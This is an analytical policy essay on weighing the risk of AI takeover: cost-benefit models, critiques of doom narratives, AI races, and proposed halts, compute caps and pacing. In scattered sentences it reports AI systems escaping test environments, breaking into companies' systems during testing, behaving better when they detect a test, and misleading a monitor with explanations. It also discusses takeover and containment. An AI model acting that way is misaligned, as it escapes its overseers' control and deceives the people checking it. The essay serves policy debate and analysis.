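With the low and high official values, the result is $2.3 trillion or $7.3 trillion. These figures count only deaths among Americans alive now, so they leave out foreigners, future generations and whatever survivors of a takeover would lose. The central estimate comes to about $14,100 per American. The method becomes less reliable for larger changes in risk, because the official values come from what people would pay for small reductions. For a cut of ten percentage points, it would give $1.4 million per person, which most people could never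 pay.

The $4.8 trillion depends on how much the policy reduces the danger, not on how large the danger is. A law that does nothing to reduce a 10% danger has no safety benefit, while a law that cuts a 0.5% danger by a fifth provides the full $4.8 trillion. A law with a one-in-ten chance of achieving that cut, and otherwise no effect, would be worth $480 billion before subtracting its cost. A law that was equally likely to lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point or raise it by the same amount, perhaps by letting a reckless rival take the lead, would be worth nothing.

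Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argue that a government needs only calculations of this kind. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, they combine published estimates of the risk over the next century from AI (10%), engineered pandemics (3%) and nuclear war (5%). If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. They define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion of the world's roughly nine billion people. An American's chance of dying in one within ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The estimates are as disputed as any others, but Shulman and Thornley say that they need not be accurate, because it is often enough that the risk exceeds some low value.

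In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones models a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. If each life is worth $10 million, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of a year's GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the people at risk.

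Nobody knows what spending on AI safety would achieve, so Jones ran the model with ten million combinations of assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero. His rough test for spending anything at all multiplies three numbers:

- the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate;
- the number of years available;
- the amount people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP.

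If the product is below 1, the best choice is to spend nothing. In the central case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It falls to 0.3 if the danger is 0.1% instead of 1%, and to 0.6 if the danger stays at 1% but spending works a fifth as well. So even someone who is sure the danger is real has no reason to pay for measures that hardly reduce it.

### What risk would growth justify?

Precautions can also do harm if they delay or prevent useful technology. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones imagines an AI that would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but might kill everyone as soon as people start to use it. He asks how large that one-off risk could be before society should refuse to use it.

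The answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth falls as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of a person's income adds the same amount of well-being as the last. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much. When γ is 2 or 3, there is a limit to the well-being that money can provide.

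| Value of γ | Highest acceptable risk if AI only speeds up growth | Highest acceptable risk if AI also halves death rates |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1%. Longer life justifies a far larger risk, because extra years don't lose value the way extra money does. If AI halved death rates, life expectancy in the model would double from 100 years to 200. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about policy if one expects AI mainly to make people richer and the other expects it to cure ageing.

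Jones says he isn't trying to settle whether to shut AI down, and his model leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer. The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk than the table shows.

### The people who die while we wait

Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to spread the fear of superintelligence, now emphasises the deaths it might prevent. About 170,000 people die every day. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering risky surgery, and for whom refusing the operation is also dangerous.

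His simplest calculation counts only people alive today. Without superintelligence, they have on average 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at a 20-year-old's death rate people would live about 1,400 years. In that case, building superintelligence immediately would raise average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

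The 97% figure comes from comparing superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever. A government can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. In Bostrom's next model, people who count only the living should wait as long as another year of safety work would save more of them, on average, than would die of other causes in the meantime. His formula gives these waiting times:

| Risk of extinction today | Risk falls by 1% of its level each year | Risk falls by 10% of its level each year | Risk falls by 50% of its level each year |
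|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

Waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths if safety work makes almost no progress, and a short wait is enough if the work progresses very fast.

One assumption makes these waits too short. The model has 2.5% of people dying each year, to match an average of 40 remaining years of life. That would be about 200 million deaths a year worldwide. The actual number is about 62 million (170,000 a day), or about 0.8% of the population, because most people are still far from old age. Using 0.8% in the same formula raises the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year from eight months to about 11 years. The true best wait would be somewhat shorter, since the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. The model is therefore a good argument against waiting forever,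 but a much weaker one against waiting a decade.

Bostrom adds that the best wait is longer if people care less about the distant future, or value their thousandth year of life less than their fiftieth. It is shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better than life today. Old and sick people gain most from hurrying, while the young and healthy have time to wait. Effective treatments for ageing that didn't require superintelligence could justify a delay of decades, because most people would live to see the end of it. Critics complain that Bostrom never examines how likely such treatments are.

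He also expects safety work to speed up once researchers have a finished system to study, so he suggests moving quickly until one exists and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But a dangerous system would already exist during that pause. Models in 2026 have already got out of test environments, so a government that followed this advice would need much better containment first.

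In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, as supporting the acceleration of AI, which he calls "abhorrent". Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, he adds that he would not, all things considered, endorse counting only existing people. Someone who also counts future generations would usually wait longer, because those generations would lose everything to extinction but little to a delay.

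### Choosing without knowing the probability

Every calculation so far needs a probability that nobody can supply with confidence. A government can get round part of the problem by looking for policies that do well across the whole range of plausible values. Suppose, with invented figures, that a package of precautions costs $300 billion and removes a tenth of the risk of extinction. A long ban costs $30 trillion in lost growth, about a year of American GDP, and removes half of the risk. With the official value of a statistical life, the net benefits are:

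| Chance of extinction without either policy | Precautions | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +$0.2 trillion | −$28 trillion |
| 1% | +$4.5 trillion | −$6 trillion |
| 5% | +$24 trillion | +$90 trillion |

The precautions are worth having in every row, so people who disagree about the danger by a factor of 50 could all support them. The ban is worth its cost only if the danger is high, but a government that mainly wanted to avoid a huge mistake might still prefer it. If the danger is really 5%, a government that chose the precautions would forgo about $67 trillion of benefit from the ban. That is more than the roughly $28 trillion it would lose by choosing the ban over the precautions if the danger is really 0.1%.

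A government could do better by starting with precautions and imposing a ban later, once it had learned more, if it were able to wait. It therefore has a reason to pay for things that keep a later ban possible, such as inspectors who understand the technology, and an equally good reason to avoid restrictions that would be hard to lift. Bostrom worries that a brief pause could become a permanent ban, and that pausing too early could leave people unwilling to support a pause when it mattered. But a mistaken pause is much easier to reverse than a takeover.

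Waiting to learn more is useful only if new evidence can change the decision. In one of his models, Bostrom replaces a fixed launch date with a series of safety tests. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with an 80% risk would pass three tests in a row less than 1% of the time, one with a 20% risk 51% of the time, and one with a 10% risk 73% of the time. Such tests would catch a very dangerous system but could hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Real tests could be less reliable, since current models often behave better when a situation looks like a test. A government also has to be willing to act on a bad result, even after a company has spent billions of dollars on the system.

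A government cannot postpone the decision indefinitely by keeping its options open. If AI research speeds up suddenly, or a company is about to release a system that nobody could recall, the government has to decide using the evidence it has.

### Could a tiny chance justify anything?

Some people object that multiplying probabilities by enormous losses can justify any demand. Suppose the future could contain 10²⁰ people, and someone claims to have a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them all. The expected benefit is 100 million lives, so a government that reasoned this way would have to give that person almost anything they asked for. The person could justify an even larger demand by claiming that the future could contain more people.

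Shulman and Thornley accept a version of this objection. They say that arguments from the vast number of possible future people "overshoot", because following them would lead governments to impose extreme sacrifices on living people for minuscule reductions in risk. Voters would reject such a policy, so Shulman and Thornley base theirs on the interests of people alive today. On that basis, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving all eight billion of them is worth 0.008 of a life, or about $113,000. Eliminating a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would be worth about $4.8 billion to the United States, or $14 per American. That would pay for some research but not justify stopping an industry.

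A risk of several percent is very different from a risk of one in a trillion. People reasonably buy fire insurance and wear seat belts against much smaller risks. If the risk from AI is around 3%, the case for precautions doesn't depend on an astronomically valuable future or an unusual decision theory. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a billion can fairly reject costly precautions, but then the dispute is about the evidence for that estimate.

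The objection still has some force against particular policies. Even if the danger is 5%, the chance that one minor regulation prevents a catastrophe might be one in ten million. Its supporters can't justify it by citing the 5%. They have to show that the small reduction in risk is real and worth what the regulation costs, as they would for a new road safety rule.

### If AIs took humanity's place

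Some people would not think it a tragedy if humans lost control, or even died out, as long as AIs carried on something valuable. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award, has argued that AIs will inevitably succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it. Jonas would have disagreed, since he held that humanity itself must continue.

Accepting AI as humanity's successor does not change the $4.8 trillion calculation. The calculation counts the deaths of living people, and those deaths would still count if the AIs that killed them went on to build a splendid civilisation. A person who is willing to be replaced by an AI has no right to make that choice for others.

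Whether AIs would create a good future after a takeover matters more to people who care about the long future. Suppose one of them thinks there is a 30% chance that this future would be as good as humanity's, and that it would otherwise be worthless. The expected loss of future value from a takeover is then 30% smaller, which still leaves most of the case for caution. To reverse that case, they would have to be nearly certain that the AIs would do well, or believe that an AI civilisation would be much better than a human one.

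People who welcome AI successors would also have to say what makes a successor worth having. Almost anyone would consider an AI that felt nothing and filled the galaxy with paperclips a poor one. They therefore have their own reason to slow down until they can tell whether an AI has experiences and what it values, because waiting would do little harm to their goal and nobody could reverse a takeover by the wrong successor.

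## What harm could policy led by this fear do?

Caution can slow growth and delay cures, and these are the harms economists find easiest to count. Critics of the fear mostly point to other harms. They say it draws attention away from people AI is already harming, serves the companies that voice it, puts the technology under the control of a few, and pushes countries into a race.

### Attention for present harms

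In June 2023, a few weeks after researchers and company heads signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, the journal Nature published an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editorial dismissed "fearmongering narratives", called for serious discussion of actual risks, and complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists was dominating the debate.

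James O'Sullivan writes in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) that while people debate whether a future AI might eliminate humanity, they are not discussing the Amazon warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm dictates. He sees the same pattern in government, where an American executive order mentioned civil rights and labour but placed its strictest requirements on the makers of very large models, and Britain set up a taskforce to study extreme risks. Scholars may overlook such problems too. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered politics, infrastructure or the power of large technology companies.

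The philosopher Huw Price wrote *Big Bang, Low Bar* in reply to the *Nature* editorial. He asks why governments shouldn't deal with both kinds of risk, especially since rules made now will limit what anyone can do later. He accepts that time and money are limited, but argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. To set aside human extinction, *Nature*'s editors would have had to be nearly certain that it wouldn't happen, and Price says they can't have had the expertise to be that sure. His principle is a good reason to investigate the danger, but it can't be used to decide how much of a safety budget the danger should get.

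Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether stories about extinction make people care less about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The table shows how the extinction stories changed people's ratings of immediate harms.

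| Experiment | What people rated | Scale | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024, 3,000 Americans | AI's ability to cause the harms | 1–5 | +0.18 |
| May 2024, 3,000 Americans and Britons | How likely the harms are | 1–10 | +0.36 |
| May 2024, 3,000 Americans and Britons | How much the harms would matter | 1–10 | −0.42 |
| June 2024, 4,800 Americans | AI's ability to cause the harms | 1–5 | +0.12 |
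| June 2024, 4,800 Americans | How likely the harms are | 1–10 | +0.07 |
| June 2024, 4,800 Americans | How much the harms would matter | 1–10 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Three or four of that many tests would look significant by chance, so they corrected for this. After the correction, only the rise of 0.18 was clearly significant. The fall of 0.42, the one sign of distraction, just missed the usual threshold and did not reappear in the larger June experiment. Participants also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

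This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make individuals forget about bias or lost jobs. But a parliament could still be distracted, because it has limited time to pass laws, whereas a person can rate every danger highly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To show that governments are distracted, someone would have to find laws on present harms that failed because legislators were busy with extinction. O'Sullivan's examples show where governments put their effort, but not what they would have done otherwise.

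Campaigners who want action on extinction may have their own reason to talk about nearer harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of the researchers work for campaigning organisations. They ran the test before Coxon's resignation, which showed that a warning of extinction can reach a very large audience, though it is unclear whether that audience will still care in a year.

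### Who gains from the warnings

The science writer Philip Ball thinks journalists have asked far too little about where the story of an AI takeover comes from. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), he argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. On this view, the warnings are also boasts, because only a genius could build something so dangerous. O'Sullivan adds that the warnings justify enormous valuations for companies without a clear path to profit. They also let each company present its own speed as a safety measure, since a less careful rival might otherwise build the technology first.

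The timing of the September warnings encouraged this suspicion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw Hubinger's post, which came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as either a gaffe or calculated "fear marketing". But marketing seems an unlikely motive, because Hubinger also said that the company still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control, and few investors would want to read that.

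One test of the charge is to look at people who lost something by speaking. Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic when he left, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, and he resigned two months before it would have become his, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He denied that the warning was a marketing stunt and said that executives express more fear in private than to the press, according to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Hubinger's case is less clear because he kept his job.

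These sacrifices are strong evidence of sincerity, but people have given up far more for beliefs that were false. Ball's complaint still partly holds, because he is objecting to the assumption that the people who build a technology must know best what it will do to the world. Knowing how to train a language model doesn't make someone good at predicting how governments, rivals and markets will respond to it. But the industry did not invent the story. Turing and Good warned of machines surpassing people decades before any of these companies existed, and O'Sullivan himself traces the idea back to the 1950s.

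Different versions of the charge also predict opposite behaviour from companies. Some critics say that companies spread fear to invite regulation that shuts out smaller rivals, while Nature's editors said that the fear "weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The charge is hard to test if both supporting and opposing regulation count as evidence for it. The companies' record is mixed. According to a 2025 essay in New Humanist, OpenAI and others lobbied against a Californian bill on catastrophic risks, which failed in 2024 although four in five Americans supported it, while Anthropic has generally favoured more regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation of why investment and alarm grew together: ChatGPT's success attracted investment, which made people worry.

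*The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) points out that AI may kill everyone even if AI bosses are trying to fool us. Price would ignore attacks on a messenger's motives unless they bear on whether the message is credible. Motives matter more when a company proposes a particular law. A $10 million licence would barely affect a company with $10 billion in revenue, but it could force a start-up to close. Legislators should look for that effect even if the company's fear is sincere.

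### Keeping AI in few hands

People who expect a takeover often want only a few organisations to have powerful AI, because governments can watch a handful of companies more easily than thousands. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, who object to basing policy on forecasts of extinction, call this nonproliferation, a term borrowed from nuclear weapons policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that it would make society more fragile.

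They also argue that enforcement would become more intrusive over time. The methods for building AI are widely known, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep making it easier. A government that only has to inspect a few giant data centres today would later have to inspect ordinary ones, and eventually perhaps private computers. The essay in New Humanist cites a 2024 report that proposed worldwide monitoring of the computing power used to train advanced models. The report itself warned that this could "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes".

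Narayanan and Kapoor also expect nonproliferation to create single points of failure. If hospitals, banks and power companies all rely on the same model, one flaw exposes all of them, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread widely in the 2000s. Fewer outside researchers could examine the models closely enough to find such flaws. If someone stole a model that the authorities had counted on keeping secret, a society that had neglected other defences would be unprepared.

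Kapoor and Narayanan would rather governments aimed for resilience, the ability to absorb many kinds of failure and recover. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so training it to refuse won't stop fraud. Spam filters and secure browsers work whoever wrote the email. Similarly, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whether or not the customer used AI. A follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, points out that software for finding security flaws has outperformed unaided humans for years. Although anyone could download it, defenders gained most because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that 15-year-olds could once bring down major websites.

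Concentration also gives whoever controls the companies more power over everyone else. In February 2026, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, the US government barred Anthropic and any business that used its products from government contracts. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its AI for domestic surveillance or for weapons beyond human control. The government could have made an even stronger threat if it had also issued licences to build AI. But OpenAI and others quickly offered to do what Anthropic would not, so having many suppliers did not stop the government from getting what it wanted.

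### When one failure is enough

Whether spreading AI widely makes people safer depends on whether they can recover from the worst failure. In an invented example, each model has a 1% chance of failing badly each year, independently of the others. If 1,000 hospitals all use one model, there is a 1% chance each year that they all fail together. If ten models serve 100 hospitals each, the chance that all the hospitals fail together is practically zero. But if a single failure could lead to a takeover, ten models are worse than one, because the chance that at least one fails rises from 1% to about 9.6%.

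Narayanan and Kapoor write that promoting competition and releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend these measures, cautiously, and want governments to be ready to change course. That advice is reasonable for competition law, which a government can amend, but much weaker for open release of the most powerful models, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. By their own standard, a good policy should at least do no harm if its assumptions turn out to be wrong, and releasing those models could do irreversible harm.

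Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that catastrophic misalignment is speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They expect organisations to give an AI important decisions only after it has proved reliable at less important ones. If a robot broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly, its owner would stop using it long before letting it run a factory. This is a good answer to stories about an AI that takes instructions too literally, but it doesn't deal well with an AI that behaves well because it thinks someone is watching. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. In 2026, though, models broke into real companies' systems during testing, before anyone had trusted them with important decisions, and one AI monitor missed nearly all of a model's misconduct because it accepted the model's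 explanations.

Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience is still strong where it doesn't depend on spreading the most powerful models. Incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government would help against fraud, accidents and a takeover attempt, as well as some of the present harms that O'Sullivan says governments neglect. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit in the follow-up essay that resilience needs many agencies to cooperate for years, and that the US government is bad at this. Restricting a company is easier, because a president can do it with one signature.

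### Racing and threatening

Nature's editorial also said that the spectre of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to compete to benefit from it and control it. O'Sullivan likewise thinks that when people say whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate permanently, it seems patriotic to race and reckless to hold back.

Fear of a takeover gives a government a reason to race only if it also believes that its own AI would be safer than a rival's. Otherwise, it gains nothing by being first to build something that will overthrow it. Suppose that each of two governments puts the chance of losing control at 20% if it builds superintelligence itself and 40% if the other does, and each is sure that the other will go ahead. Each then expects to halve the danger by building it first. But if the race leaves so little time for safety work that the chance rises to 50% whoever wins, both face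 more danger than if either had let the other proceed slowly. New Humanist finds the same attitude among AI company leaders, who tend to trust their own future superintelligence and fear everyone else's.

Believing that AI is extraordinarily powerful can lead to a race to develop it, even without fear of a takeover. The forum post *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but says their policies may be right for a different reason. It argues that if AI is that powerful, the West must keep control of AI's direction and not let its own defences fall behind.

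It is hard to say how much of the present rivalry comes from doomsday talk, since governments would want better weapons and richer economies anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor see little sign that countries are rushing to adopt AI carelessly. They point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power, because a reactor accident mostly hurts the country that has the reactor. But they leave military AI out of their analysis, and a takeover would not stay within one country's borders. Fear can also encourage restraint. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down four days after he responded to Coxon's post. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI publicly agreed, though so far all four have only made statements.

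Threats are a more direct danger. Soares told The Spectator that countries should back a treaty against superintelligence with force and, as a last resort, be prepared to bomb data centres, even those of a rogue state with nuclear weapons. If everyone believes such a threat, it may never have to be carried out, and states have used force to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. But the case for the policy depends heavily on how likely a takeover is. Suppose that bombing a nuclear-armed country has a 10% chance of starting a war that kills five billion people, which is 500 million expected deaths. For someone who sees a 3% chance that AI kills all eight billion people, the expected toll from AI is 240 million, so the attack would be a mistake even if it removed the danger completely. For Soares, who thinks that outcome is close to certain, the attack would be easy to justify. No government should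 risk a nuclear war on an estimate that informed people disagree about this much.

### A false alarm and an ignored warning

In the 1990s the US government argued that encryption software would let criminals hide their communications from the police. As Kapoor and Narayanan recount, the government restricted exports, proposed that every product include a "backdoor" for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The warning was partly right, since criminals do use encryption, but officials gave far too little weight to everyone else who would need it, and a backdoor for the police would also have been a target for thieves.

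Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists predictions of doom that have not come true, from nuclear war, pollution and exhausted resources, overpopulation, and global warming. These failures are a good reason not to be certain of doom, but they are weak evidence about whether the dangers were real. If each of the four had an independent 5% chance of destroying civilisation, there would still be about an 81% chance that none of them did. People also took precautions against some of them, and a destroyed civilisation could not have added its own case to the list.

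Seven astronauts died aboard the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 because managers were not worried enough about a danger their engineers had reported. Price writes that Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied the rubber seals in the booster rockets, had warned his managers six months earlier that the seals could fail and cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". The night before the launch was freezing, which made the seals more likely to fail. Boisjoly and his colleagues argued for hours against launching, and the company at first recommended a delay. One NASA official said he was appalled, and another asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. The company's managers then overruled their engineers. After the disaster, NASA's management told the official inquiry that it aimed for a risk of one in 100,000, while NASA's engineers put the risk at about one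 in 100.

The two cases differ in what the people giving the warning knew and what they asked for. Boisjoly knew the seals and asked for a short delay on one cold morning, whereas the officials worried about encryption feared its misuse in general and asked for lasting powers over a technology available to everyone. Warnings about superintelligence resemble both. They come partly from people who build the systems, as Boisjoly's did, but nobody has yet seen the part that is supposed to fail. Some of those people ask for a pause before one particular launch, and others want permanent control over computing.

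### The fear and the laws

Many of these harms would follow from the same laws even if fear had not motivated them. A worldwide system for monitoring computers would let governments watch their critics, an expensive licence would protect large companies, and widespread reliance on one model would spread its flaws. People who support such measures have to justify these effects even if they are right about the danger.

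Fear itself does harm by changing how people make decisions. The New Humanist essay warns of a "sacred value", a commitment that people refuse to weigh against anything else. Someone who treats human survival this way may see public debate, court appeals and expiry dates for measures as dispensable, because extinction is irreversible. Fear can also lead people to accept a company's account of its own product, or to overlook how much they are trusting their own side in an AI race. Even when a measure is sensible, frightened legislators may pass it so quickly that nobody notices its faults.

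Expiry dates and judicial review can limit the damage from haste, because they force a government to justify a law again after the panic has passed. The European Union's AI Act requires periodic reviews but has no fixed expiry date. These safeguards do much less about harms built into the law. For example, a surveillance system intrudes on people from its first day, and a war that began with an attack on a data centre would not end when the law expired.

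## Which policies have been proposed or adopted, and what must be true for them to make sense?

Proposals range from halting development worldwide to relying on existing laws. No government has banned the development of superintelligence. The United States, home to most of the leading companies, mainly uses voluntary agreements and occasional government orders. That may change, because the Democrats who won back Congress in November 2026 stress the need to regulate AI (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

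### An international halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) states that if researchers build it with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction", and that only an aggressive policy response can prevent this. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty under which nobody could own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also ban publishing research on more efficient AI methods.

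MIRI is nearly certain of disaster, but a halt could be justified at a much lower probability. The probability would have to be at least several percent, the halt would have to remove a large part of the danger, and there would have to be no milder measure that works nearly as well. If the danger is tiny, a halt would give up an enormous benefit. For example, if a safe superintelligence could prevent a tenth of the world's deaths, each year of delay would lead to about six million preventable deaths.

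In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon signed the statement.

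People can support this ban without sharing MIRI's near-certainty of disaster, since someone who sees a 10% chance might also want evidence of safety first. But the statement does not specify who would enforce the ban, and researchers might never reach the consensus it requires. LeCun and Yampolskiy still disagree about whether people could recover from a failure, so a ban meant to be temporary could last for decades.

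### Limits on compute and autonomy

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, sets out in more detail what to forbid and what to allow. He argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. A program that predicts protein shapes is highly capable but narrow, and a chatbot that acts only when asked is general but has little autonomy. Aguirre would encourage companies to build such "Tool AI", which he thinks could transform medicine and science while people stay in charge.

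He proposes four measures:

- Companies would measure and report their compute, the amount of calculation they use to train and run AI.
- Governments would cap compute for training, to keep systems from becoming too powerful, and for running them, to keep them from operating too fast.
- Developers of systems with all three dangerous properties would face strict liability, meaning that they would pay for any harm even if they had been careful. Makers of more limited systems would be exempt.
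- The most capable systems would need extensive safety guarantees before anyone built them, and weaker ones would face lighter rules.

If the fear of takeover is mistaken, this plan would do less harm than a full halt, as long as tools can provide most of the benefits. But restricting AI to tools is harder now than when Aguirre wrote in March 2025, when AI systems were still poor at working alone. Companies now sell agents that work for hours without supervision, so a strict limit on autonomy would take products away from existing customers. Anyone with access to a general chatbot can also make it more autonomous by writing a short program that feeds its answers back to it as new instructions.

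### Could anyone verify a halt?

The main practical objection to a halt or a compute cap is that a country could cheat in secret. Aguirre would start by requiring American companies to register any training run of more than 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of roughly 1,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip in 2024, can perform 10¹⁸ operations a second, so it could reach that threshold in about 116 days. The cluster would need only a megawatt or two of electricity, no more than many factories use, so inspectors could not find it from its power use alone.

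Aguirre replies that governments can control specialised AI chips because only a handful of companies make them. Manufacturers could record every sale and build limits into the chips, much as phone makers build in security features. Software updates could add some of these controls to existing chips, but more reliable ones would require new designs.

This would make a very large secret project difficult, but it would become less effective as researchers found ways to do more with fewer chips. If the compute needed for a given ability halved each year, a project that once needed 1,000 chips would need about eight after seven years. Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate this with the limit in their book, which looks extreme today, and with their ban on publishing research. That limit would also require the intrusive inspections that Narayanan and Kapoor expect from any attempt to keep AI in few hands.

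Imperfect verification can still deter cheating. If spies and inspectors had a 30% chance of discovering a secret project each year, they would have about a 66% chance of discovering it within three years. Discovery would matter only if other countries then made the cheater stop. A halt therefore seems enforceable for some years against projects that need huge numbers of chips, but nobody has shown that it could last for decades.

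A government must also want the halt more than it wants to win the race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first country to build superintelligence could overpower all others. People who hold this view and people who expect AI to cause extinction largely agree on how fast AI will improve and how powerful it will become. They disagree on whether its builders could control it, and therefore on whether to race or halt.

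Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that racing to build superintelligence would be a mistake for the United States even on fairly optimistic assumptions. Its rival might win, the race might start a war, or both countries might lose control of what they build. They also think that China does not yet appear determined to race. If that is right, the United States would lose less by holding back than opponents of restraint fear, and racing might prompt China to race too.

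### Thresholds and pacing

Some measures take effect only if AI becomes more dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a policy that names certain abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Each policy also lists the safeguards the company must have in place before it continues to develop or deploy a model with those abilities. Someone who doubts that AI will ever be that capable can accept such a policy, because it requires little if the abilities never appear. But the company sets the threshold, decides whether a model has crossed it and can change the policy afterwards.

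Judging whether a threshold has been met can also involve forecasting. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for progress that AI has accelerated. In a securities filing on 10 November 2026, the company announced that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. That is a cautious way to apply the rule, but a less cautious company could have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence.

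Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Unlike most forecasts in this debate, this one can be checked by late 2027.

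Amodei's plan has three steps. Each leading company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, as some banks do for their supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on how fast AI improves. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

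Many employees of leading AI companies support the idea. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of them signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic has since started working with embedded evaluators. The second step is harder because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei accepts that this step will need government support.

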